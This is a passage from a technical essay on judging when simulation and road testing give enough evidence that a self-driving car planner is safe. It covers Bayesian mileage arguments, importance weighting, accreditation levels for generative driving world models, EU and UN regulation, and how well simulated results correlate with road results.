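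Rarer situations need fewer tests. Myers and Saigol divide the tolerable rate per hour of driving by how often the situation arises per hour. If the limit is one fatal crash in ten million hours, a situation that arises every hour may end in a fatal crash at most once in ten million occurrences. For a situation that arises every thousand hours, the limit is one in 10,000, and 30,000 tests without a fatal crash can establish that the system meets it. Their scheme applies the limit to each kind of situation separately, so an assessor would also have to check the sum, because a hundred kinds that each just pass could together produce a hundred times the tolerable rate.

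### Road mileage, then and now

The best-known argument of this kind is about real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe through test driving alone.

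A fleet can now drive 275 million miles in under a year and a half. Waymo's cars cover about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports. Over that distance, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). This 82% reduction implies roughly 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. An independent study of some 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often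 than human drivers* (2026).

This is a great deal of evidence about injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the rate of reported injuries, and Waymo has driven further and measured a much larger improvement. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, however, was for deaths. It allowed none, and it assumed that neither the car nor the way people used it changed. Strigini (2025), in a post to a mailing list of safety engineers titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the best possible conditions is certainly too optimistic. Strigini also distinguishes judging whether a fleet has proved safe in service from the harder task of deciding whether to approve a new type before it enters service. Aviation regulators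 can see that most large airliner types have had few accidents, but when a new type arrives they have to judge whether it will be one of the exceptions.

Simulating more miles does not solve the problem by itself. Baidu's Apollo World can generate at most roughly the 97,000 km a day that Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would drive, so it would also need about 12 years to cover 275 million miles. More computers would shorten this, but the simulated driving would still have to include each kind of situation in realistic proportions.

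### Confidence from before the test

Assessors have some knowledge of a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference lets them combine test results with earlier grounds for confidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Assessors can seldom justify every detail of this distribution, so they make some up. When the tests produce few failures or none, the result may depend mostly on those made-up details.

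Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a stated target. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that belief. The assessor finds the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test results, and uses that level of confidence.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They assumed that the developer aimed for a fatality rate ε, a hundred times lower than the human rate p, and that the assessor was 90% confident the car had achieved it. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without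 a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), so 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor begins with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

The method does not always shorten testing. With the same 90% prior, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the car is better than the developer's target. The method can also require many more miles when failures occur: in an example with 43 deaths, the conservative calculation requires 79 billion miles, while Kalra and Paddock's approach requires 5 billion.

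Generated tests might contribute most by supporting prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues list simulation as one possible basis for it, along with verification of simple backup safety systems. In their example, starting with 90% confidence rather than 10% reduces the road testing required by about 400 million miles. But assessors would need a defensible way to convert simulated results into a confidence percentage. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for this and, until one exists, recommend a prior that favours no failure rate over another.

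The test records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that must recognise dangerous driving situations and can fail by missing one or by raising a false alarm. They found that when logs don't record which type of failure occurred, assessors can make dangerously optimistic claims even if they try to use the logs cautiously.

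### What a new release does to the record

Developers usually update their software while the miles accumulate. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suppose that version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and that version B then replaces it. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count towards B, which needs no more. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs 19 million fatality-free miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

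This apparent paradox arises because the assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. The assessor was 90% confident that A met its target, but has no such direct confidence in B, only an 80% belief that B is no worse than A. A's clean miles cannot reduce the remaining 20% doubt, because they would be just as likely if A were excellent and B dangerous. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A even increase the number that B needs, because they make it more likely that A was exceptionally good and B is not.

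Waymo currently drives 19 million miles in about five weeks and 170 million in about ten months. Few developers would hold a release for ten months. Lucia reported that Baidu averaged some 700,000 km of road testing per version, which is about 2% of 19 million miles. A claim about deaths therefore has to rest mainly on the argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. A closed-loop simulator has an advantage over the road here, because testers can run both versions through the same scenario families within days and look for situations that only the new one handles badly.

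Evidence loses value when operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace only about 120 from the new one, and each additional old one helps less. They leave extending this framework to software updates for future work.

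### Frequencies for generated scenarios

Defenders of coverage have a serious objection to this approach. The sum over families depends on the operational profile, but a generated scenario has no known frequency on real roads, and coverage doesn't require one. If a tester runs 500 seeds of a pedestrian stepping out in fog, that number reflects only the tester's interest. Within the family, the mix of walking speeds and traffic gaps depends on the prompt, the model's training data and the rules for background traffic. Discarding defective runs changes the mix again. If night scenes are defective more often than day scenes, the valid runs will contain too few night scenes.

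Zhao and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that the operational profile is hard to estimate and that it changes with new roads and roadworks. In a closed loop, the profile also depends on the planner because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, an automated system can influence which situations it gets into. The cautious planner did this when it waited at the line until a pedestrian arrived. A profile measured from human drivers may therefore be wrong for the planner under test.

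Importance weighting, which statisticians call importance sampling, is the usual way to estimate a real failure rate from tests that deliberately contain too many rare situations. The tester multiplies each failure by the ratio between the scenario's probability in real use, Op(x), and its probability in the test, g(x):

θ ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × Op(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 if the planner failed in run i and 0 if it did not. Suppose fog with a pedestrian occurs in one of every 1,000 real left turns, but the tester includes it in 500 of 1,000 runs. Each failure in those 500 runs gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the planner fails in ten of them and in none of the other runs, the raw failure rate is 1% and the weighted estimate is 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

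That estimate could be far too low. The 500 ordinary runs contained no failures, but on their own they can't rule out a failure probability as high as 0.6% in ordinary left turns, which is 300 times the weighted estimate. Weighting corrects for the surplus of fog, but it doesn't make up for the ordinary driving that the tester left out.

The method also needs both Op(x) and g(x). Testers could estimate Op(x) from fleet recordings, but an estimate that is ten times too low makes the foggy scenario's contribution ten times too small. For a generative simulator, g(x) is hard to obtain because it is the probability of the run the simulator produced, and the prompt doesn't determine that run. As a practical compromise, testers can count how often broad conditions such as fog, darkness and short gaps occur in the finished traces, and weight by those frequencies. This assumes that, within each combination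 of conditions, the generated runs resemble real ones in every way that affects the planner. Weighting can't account for fog if the simulator never produces it. Betschinske and colleagues identify the choice of a good test distribution as the main difficulty, especially when many variables matter at once.

Finally, a failure in the simulator must mean that the planner would have failed in the same situation on the road. Salako and Muhammad note that methods that speed up testing by steering it towards rare events typically need validated simulation models, among other demanding inputs. Zhao and colleagues propose checking the resulting estimate with a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which compares the failure probability estimated in simulation with the one estimated from real driving.

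## The third answer: no result counts until the simulator is accredited

The first two answers both count simulated runs and assume that the simulator responds to the planner roughly as the road would. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that testers should not assume this of a generative world model. In their view, none of the model's results count as evidence, however many runs there are, until someone has shown that the model is fit for the purpose.

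This answer is based on an engineering practice called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a simulator meets its specification, and validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the decision to accept it for that use. An accredited simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. One used to test emergency braking needs accurate brakes and tyres, but its trees can look unrealistic.

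### An unverified simulator

In conventional simulation, testers use a simulator they already trust to assess an unproven planner. Engineers wrote the equations for the tyres, brakes and sensors, and can check each part against physics or recorded measurements. Some error remains, but they can measure it. If the simulated car stops in 38 metres and the real one in 40, the tester knows that the simulator understates the stopping distance by two metres and can allow for that.

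A generative world model usually has no separate brake model to check. It learns from recordings how the view tends to change after a driver brakes, and it produces futures that nobody recorded. The tester is using one unverified system to assess another, which Oefinger and colleagues call the trust inversion. They consider the problem less serious for simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive, because engineers can compare the rendered scene with the original footage.

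They also call the difference between a generative model and reality immeasurable, which is too strong, since their own proposal depends on measuring it under some conditions. A tester can give the model the start of a recorded drive and the driver's actions, then compare the generated video with the rest of the recording. But this checks the model only for actions that drivers took.

### Actions that drivers rarely take

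The model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. It learns this from driving data, usually from human drivers. If drivers rarely took an action in a given situation, the model has few examples of what followed and has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. It is a case of off-policy evaluation, the problem of assessing one decision-maker with data that another produced.

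Suppose a planner has a fault that makes it brake hard on an empty road. In the recordings, drivers who braked hard nearly always had something in front of them. A model that has learned this association might respond to the braking by generating a stopped car ahead. The needless stop would then look like good driving, and the test would miss the fault.

The gap matters most for faulty planners, which are the ones that most need testing. A planner that drives like a careful person mostly takes actions that are common in the recordings, while a faulty one leads to situations the model has few examples of.

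Checking runs one at a time, as WM-Cov does, offers limited protection. An auditor can reject a run in which a car appears from nowhere. But if the simulated car always stops slightly sooner than a real one would, every run looks plausible and is wrong in the same direction. The tester needs measurements from outside the simulator to discover this.

### The five levels of admissibility

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. A simulator must satisfy each level before it can reach the next.

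| Level | Evidence required | What the tester may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent over time | Nothing about the planner |
| L1: response to actions | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos | The simulator responds to the planner, though perhaps not correctly |
| L2: declared limits | Stated training conditions and maximum run length, checks against real behaviour, and refusal of anything outside the limits | Results are valid within the limits |
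| L3: attributable failures | Known signs that the model has left its limits, and a procedure for separating its failures from the planner's | The tester can tell what caused a failure, but results outside the limits still don't count |
| L4: agreement with reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes within the limits | Good results in simulation predict good results on the road and count as assurance evidence |

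L0 is a minimum requirement, because a planner can't drive through a street that dissolves after two seconds. L0 doesn't test how the world responds to the planner, so a model that produced the same high-quality video whichever way the planner steered could pass L0 but would fail L1. A model can pass L1 and still be physically wrong, for instance if the car turns left on command but far more tightly than a real car could.

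L2 is the first level at which results have any validity. Engineers specify the conditions a conventional simulator is meant for, but a generative model's limits depend on its training data, so developers have to estimate them statistically. Such data can be narrow. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the validation recordings in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives that researchers often use for driving world models, come from normal sunny daytime conditions. A model trained on a similar mix would have seen little fog.

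The simulator must also detect and stop runs that go beyond its limits. Oefinger and colleagues suggest two methods. The first is conformal prediction. The developer scores how unusual each situation in a familiar set is, and sets a threshold that only, say, 5% of them exceed. The simulator rejects any situation that scores above the threshold. This controls how often it rejects familiar situations by mistake, but not how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. The guarantee also requires new familiar situations to be statistically similar to the original set, which may not be the case when an unusual planner is driving.

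The second method is to train several models and reject a run when their predictions disagree. This is simple, but models trained on the same recordings can agree and all be wrong.

For L3, developers need records of real failures, such as times when a human took over from a self-driving car, to calibrate their procedure for attributing failures. L4 then requires that results in simulation agree with results on the road, so the third answer includes the fourth as its last step.

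### Testing Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two publicly available driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), to find out whether the model with the better-looking video also followed commands better.

They chose 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and paired each clip with a commanded path. For Vista, they used videos released with ACT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of how well world models follow driving commands. They generated Epona's videos themselves. For measurement, they used ACT-Bench's ACT-Estimator, a neural network that infers the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and path from a video.

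Before using the estimator, the researchers checked it on real clips, where its paths were off by 0.77 m on average. They also rebuilt ACT-Bench's rules for labelling manoeuvres, and the resulting labels matched the estimator's on 93.4% of clips, close to the 94.0% that ACT-Bench reports. Their scoring program reproduced ACT-Bench's published score of 30.7% for Vista, but Epona had no published score to check against.

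| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, adjusted to give more weight to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Fréchet Trajectory Distance (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
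| Time for which the average error stays within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) measures how much a set of generated videos differs statistically from a set of real ones, using features that a neural network extracts. Vista had the better FVD, but Epona followed commands more often. With eight manoeuvres, a model that ignored its commands would match them about 12.5% of the time. Both did much better, so both passed L1.

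L1 shows that the commands have some effect, but a tester needs considerably more than that. Vista passed even though two thirds of its videos showed the wrong manoeuvre. If a planner commanded a stop and the video showed the car continuing, the planner's next decision would respond to a situation that its command should have prevented.

The average also hides large differences between manoeuvres. Epona was nearly perfect on curves and at constant speed, but both models were poor at starting from rest and coming to a stop. Imprecise boundaries between ACT-Bench's categories may explain part of this weakness, but it is still serious for the unprotected left turn, in which the planner often has to stop at the line, wait and set off again.

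### How long a generated run stays accurate

Oefinger and colleagues measured how long each model followed its commands accurately. They cut every path to its first h seconds and averaged the distance from the commanded path over all 400 clips. The horizon was the longest h they tested at which this average error was at most 1.8 m, half the width of a standard US lane. The error grew by about 1.06 m per second for Vista and 0.53 m per second for Epona. With a looser limit of 3 m, Vista stayed within the limit for 2.8 seconds and Epona for the whole video.

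They chose 1.8 m so that the car's path would stay in its own lane, but this doesn't account for the car's width. A car that starts in the middle of the lane and moves 1.8 m sideways is halfway into the next lane. If the car is 1.8 m wide, it touches the line after moving 0.9 m. At the measured rates, Vista's average error would reach 0.9 m in about 0.8 seconds and Epona's in about 1.7. Some of this error is along the road, which is less likely to put the car in the wrong lane. An error of 0.9 m is also hard to measure with an estimator whose own average error is 0.77 m.

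Even the longer horizons are short compared with a left turn that includes a wait for traffic. They are also averages, so individual videos may go wrong much earlier.

Neither model has reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues compared the generated paths with the commands, not with how a real car would have moved, and they did not test whether the models could recognise and refuse unfamiliar conditions. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the reason the rankings reversed cannot be determined from this experiment. Comparing one pair of models can show that the model with better video sometimes responds less well to actions, but not how often this happens.

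The researchers checked the estimator's accuracy on real footage but then used it on generated footage, where flickering or distorted objects might cause errors. Some apparent failures to follow commands may therefore be estimation errors.

### Evidence from larger benchmarks

DrivingGen covers 14 models and shows a similar separation. Zhou and colleagues used 400 samples from varied places and weather, half of them with a path for the ego vehicle to follow. On that half, the general-purpose video model Wan2.2 had the best FVD, 194.4, while Vista's was about twice as high, 392.8. But Vista had the smallest average deviation from the given path, 19.70 against 27.39 for Wan2.2, though general video models may have been at a disadvantage because the path was an optional input. Zhou and colleagues found that no model combined the best visual realism with the best motion. They too warn that visual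 defects can disrupt the program that recovers the path from the video.

They also used an AI model to judge whether each road user's disappearance had a plausible explanation, such as passing behind a van. In the same half of the samples, between 3% and 25% of each model's videos contained an unexplained disappearance. If a pedestrian disappears just before the ego vehicle arrives, the planner passes a test it might have failed. Testers could easily miss this because they tend to examine crashes more closely than uneventful runs.

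DrivingGen doesn't include closed-loop tests. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a benchmark with 24 measures of quality, and no model came first on all of them. The closed-loop part tests an existing planner in worlds generated by five models. The planner scored 71% to 79% in open loop on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort, but in closed loop it completed only 7% to 14% of the route before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. Human raters gave the generated videos average scores of only about 2 to 3 out of 10 for realism, physical plausibility and safe behaviour.

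Liang and colleagues take the low completion rates as evidence against the generated worlds, but a developer testing the planner could conclude from the same rates that the planner is very poor. L3 requires a way to attribute failures because the completion rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

These measurements cover research models and general video generators, so they don't show how the 2026 simulators from Waymo, NVIDIA and Baidu would score. Those companies could measure and publish the scores.

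### Objections to the five levels

Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that L2 is not yet fully workable, because no general method exists for defining a model's training limits and reliably detecting when a run has left them. They also note that the real-world failure data needed for L3 are scarce, and that data from one kind of robot may be of little use for another. More computing power would not solve either problem.

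Researchers also haven't tested whether the five levels are in the right order, or whether together they are enough. The order is open to question. L3 focuses on failures at and beyond the simulator's limits, but a tester also needs to know what caused a crash inside those limits. A developer could measure the correlation required for L4 without a working method of refusal, and might reasonably consider the correlation better evidence than a pass at L2.

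A more fundamental difficulty is that strict limits exclude much of what makes generated worlds useful. An L2 simulator would have to reject runs like Waymo's tornado and elephant demonstrations if it lacked relevant training data. Oefinger and colleagues could reply that a convincing video of an elephant is poor evidence of how a real encounter would end. Developers can still use such runs to look for weaknesses to investigate by other means, as long as they don't count a pass as evidence of safety.

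The levels also fit some simulators better than others. Vista and Epona generate the consequences of an action directly as video, so errors in the ego vehicle's movement accumulate. Engineers can check DriveArena's Traffic Manager by conventional methods. For its image generator, WorldDreamer, they mainly need to check that the images match the positions it receives and that the planner reacts to them as it would to camera images. How realistically the background drivers respond is a separate question. This division makes accreditation easier, but an error in either part can still spoil the result.

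Finally, accreditation doesn't determine when a tester can stop. A simulator might pass all five levels before anyone has used it to test a particular planner, and the tester would still need a coverage target or a limit on residual risk. The third answer sets a strict condition for using the first two, because no number of runs from an unaccredited simulator would count.

### Credibility assessment in European law

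European law already requires something close to accreditation. Part 4 of Annex III to EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible. It covers "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" they use to validate an automated driving system, which includes generative world models. But Part 4 never mentions learned or generative models, and several of its requirements are hard to apply to them.

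Manufacturers must compare the simulator with the real world, using measures such as positions, speeds and the moment when braking begins. The regulation sets no universal limit on how far the two may differ, so manufacturers choose one and must justify it for the purpose of the test. They must also estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's results and add safety margins where necessary. If a planner clears an oncoming car by half a metre in a simulator whose positions may be off by a metre, the tester can't treat the run as a pass.

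If a model involves chance, manufacturers must describe how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. A developer of a diffusion model can record the random seed, the software version and the planner's inputs, but exact repetition may still be difficult in a closed loop because a tiny numerical difference in one image can change the planner's action and everything after it.

Manufacturers must also find out which parameters affect the results most, for example by varying them slightly. This is manageable for a parameter with a physical meaning, such as tyre friction, but a neural network's individual weights have no such meaning. Developers could vary the prompts, seeds and starting positions instead, though Part 4 doesn't specify whether this would be enough.

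The regulation differs most clearly from the five levels in how it treats conditions outside the validation tests. Much like L2, it requires the assessment to define an "envelope" within which the simulator may support approval. But it also requires manufacturers to choose validation scenarios sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios they did not validate. This can be reasonable to expect of a simulator built from physical equations, but expecting it of a generative model comes close to assuming that the action-coverage gap does not exist.

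The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and may run its own physical tests. These tests could help check the simulator on actions that drivers rarely take. For example, a test driver can brake hard for no reason on a closed track, and engineers can then check whether the simulator reproduces what happens. However, the regulation doesn't specify that the tests should include unusual actions.

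The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The amendment adds requirements for automated valet parking and begins to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with that use. It leaves the credibility assessment unchanged.

### Credibility assessment in the UN rules

The United Nations has prepared two sets of rules on automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026. The second, draft Regulation No. 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations notice.

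Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the draft global regulation doesn't prescribe a single pass mark. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment of 10 June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This requirement is similar to the declaration in L2, though a written list of limitations is much easier to produce than a simulator that detects them during a run.

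A separate proposal on draft Regulation No. 185, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns the tests that assessors use to confirm a manufacturer's claims. Assessors may run these tests virtually and may include conditions outside the planner's ODD, but the tests should stay within the simulator's scope. For example, a planner designed only for dry roads should respond safely when it starts to rain, and a simulator can help test this only if it handles rain correctly.

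Manufacturers can also use other kinds of evidence for conditions a simulator can't cover. Foretellix quotes a clause of the regulation under which assessors consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. If the simulator can't be used for tests in fog, a manufacturer might test the planner in artificial fog on a track.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance for both regulations, which a UN working party was due to consider in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that another UN group plans to submit a reference document on artificial intelligence in June 2027. The group's preparatory work includes reviewing vehicle safety systems that use AI and listing other uses. Learned simulators would be a sensible addition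 to that list, since manufacturers may by then be using them to support approval applications.

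## The fourth answer: enough when simulated results match the road

Many developers judge a simulator by how well it predicts performance on the road. If planners that do well in the simulator also do well on the road, the developer trusts the simulator's results for the next version and stops testing when those results are good enough. Agreement with the road is also L4, the last level of accreditation, but developers who rely on this answer skip the earlier levels. They check how often the simulator's predictions have been right, and don't need to know how the world model works or which situations its training data doesn't cover.

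Weather forecasters also earn trust when their predictions match what happens, and they can check those predictions every day. A developer can compare the simulator with the road only for software that has already driven there, and only in situations that software has already encountered.

### Xiaomi's six versions

The Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi made such a claim for a generative world model in November 2026. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes testing six versions of the company's planner in a closed loop generated by the world model, and reports that the simulator ranked them in the same order as tests in real vehicles did. It gives two kinds of bad driving as examples, with a Pearson correlation of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late deceleration.

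A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Xiaomi does not define the two numbers it compared or explain the minus sign. Most likely, higher is better for one number and worse for the other. For example, the simulator might give each version a score where higher is better, while road testers count hazardous lane changes per thousand kilometres. A good simulator would then produce a negative correlation.

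Six versions are very few for estimating a correlation. Fisher's transformation, the standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

where r is the correlation and n the number of versions. Ignoring the sign, the interval is 0.24 to 0.99 for hazardous lane changes and 0.09 to 0.98 for late deceleration. The true relationship could therefore be almost perfect or close to useless. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which compares planners' scores on recorded data with their performance when they drive, covers 82 models. With that many, a correlation of 0.88 would have an interval of 0.82 to 0.92.

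The matching order is better evidence than the correlations. Six versions can be ranked in 720 ways, so chance alone would rarely produce an exact match. But even a crude simulator could rank them correctly if each version was far better than the one before, and Xiaomi gives neither their scores nor the number of runs. Developers more often need to know whether a new release is slightly better than the last one.

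Xiaomi also concludes that its test environment is "highly reproducible". Reproducibility is separate from matching the road, because a simulator can give the same wrong result every time.

### Claims from Wayve and Waabi

The British developer Wayve makes a similar claim for its world model GAIA-3. In December 2025 the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that, in early studies, simulated tests with GAIA-3 closely mirrored real driving results and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. "Closely" could mean anything from similar average speeds to the same mistakes at the same junctions. The lower rejection rate means testers throw away fewer generated runs, which saves effort but does not show that the remaining runs predict how the car will drive on real roads. According to the trade site EVMagz, Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim,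 a project meant to find out whether models like GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluation.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published its method. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, a post by the company's founder, describes running the same software release twice through the same situation, once on the road and once in the simulator Waabi World. Engineers first reconstruct the real drive in detail. They use the reconstruction only for the opening moments, after which the simulator runs in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds. They then compare the two paths that the truck took:

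realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. The post shows five examples, all lane changes or merges that the truck handled well, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. It does not give the number of paired runs, Waabi's method for choosing them, or a confidence interval. The formula also does not specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 556 metres in 20 seconds at 100 km/h could be 1.7 metres off on average, nearly half a lane, and still score 99.7%.

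An average like this can also hide the runs that matter most. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 runs the simulated truck scores 99.8%. In the remaining run, the real truck brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the simulated one drives on, and the score is zero. The average is still 99.7%. Urtasun notes that the two paths differ greatly when the simulation fails to reproduce such a braking error, so the failure would be visible in the individual scores. Publishing the lowest scores would therefore be more informative than publishing the mean.

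Waabi World models other road users, sensors and computing delays explicitly, so its score is weak evidence about a model that generates video directly. But the same paired test would work for both.

An easier check is to compare the planner's decisions on real and generated images. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from Toyota's North American research division, found that the planned paths differed by a median of 0.15 metres and that the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of frames. A car that followed the human driver's recorded path also completed all 90 test events in the generated world, as it should. But even 1% disagreement can add up in a closed loop. If disagreements were independent, about a third of 40-frame runs would contain at least one, and a single wrong decision to go can determine how a left turn ends. The other traffic followed its recorded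 paths, so the check covered only how the world looked to the planner.

### Ranking, averages and rare crashes

How closely simulated results must match the road depends on the decision they inform. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It concludes that finding failures, comparing software versions, deciding whether a system passes and estimating its risk in operation need different forms of evidence.

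A developer choosing between two versions only needs to know which is safer. A simulator that halves every collision rate still ranks them correctly, because the error affects both equally. The ranking can go wrong when an error affects one version more than the other. Suppose a new version has learned to watch the brake lights of cars ahead, and the world model often draws those lights wrongly. The new version might then do worse than the old one in simulation but better on the road. Tests of earlier versions would not have revealed this problem, because those versions did not rely on brake lights.

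Training can also make a planner's open-loop score a worse guide to its closed-loop driving. When Zhu and colleagues trained a published planner to improve its open-loop score, the score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

The same could happen with a closed-loop simulator. Xiaomi also trains planners in a simulator based on its world model. One of these planners collided in 0.4% of 1,000 simulated scenes, compared with 1.2% for the better of two existing planners. Some of that improvement may come from exploiting the simulator's errors, and only road tests can show how much. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes another world model that developers use for both training and evaluation. It reports that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements but gives no quantitative road results.

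Estimating an average, such as the usual distance to the nearest vehicle, takes more than a correct ranking. If three versions have 1, 2 and 3 collisions per thousand runs in simulation and 10, 20 and 30 on the road, the correlation is perfect, but the simulated rates are ten times too low. The developer needs road measurements to correct them. Bounding the rate of a rare crash is even harder, because the road tests may not include any such crashes.

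### Using simulation to sharpen a road estimate

A developer can use an imperfect simulator to estimate averages without assuming its results are accurate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method from NVIDIA, combines a small number of road runs with many simulated ones. It uses control variates, an established statistical technique that reduces the random error in one measurement by using another that is correlated with it.

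The tester starts with n paired runs. For each, F is the result on the road and G the result of simulating the same situation. The tester then simulates k further situations from the same mix, with results G′. The estimate of the average road result is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) ΣβG′ⱼ

The number β reflects how much the road result tends to change when the simulated result changes by one unit. The best β is slightly smaller when there are few additional simulations.

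Suppose a car passes through 100 junctions, and its closest distance to another vehicle averages 10.0 metres. Simulations of the same 100 junctions average 10.6 metres, and simulations of 1,000 other junctions average 9.6. The 100 junctions were therefore easier than usual, with 1 metre more room in simulation. If β is 0.9, the corrected estimate is 10.0 − 0.9 × (10.6 − 9.6), or 9.1 metres. If the simulator puts every vehicle half a metre too far away, the error raises both simulated averages equally and cancels out.

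How much the tester gains depends on ρ, the correlation between F and G. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. As k grows, k/(k + n) approaches 1, and the variance approaches 1 − ρ² times that value. Because the correlation is squared, a moderate correlation reduces the variance much less than it might seem to. For correlations from the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the table shows how many road runs, combined with unlimited simulation, would give the same precision as 1,000 road runs alone.

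| Correlation | Road runs needed | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 10 | Closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, simulator against road |
| 0.43 | 815 | Share of junction runs that come within one second of a collision, open loop against closed loop |
| 0.07 | 995 | Speed error of a four-legged robot, simulator against reality |

The road experiment paired 138 drives through junctions and 75 on curving roads with simulations of the same drives, and added 781 and 423 simulations without a road counterpart. It measured the closest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the middle of the lane. For both measures on both kinds of road, the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate, by between 69.5% and 82.9%. The largest reduction was for closest distance at junctions, where a tester without the simulator would have needed 807 road runs to match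 the precision of 138 runs with it. That reduction is close to the limit for this many simulations, since even a perfect correlation between simulated and road results would have reduced the variance by only 85%.

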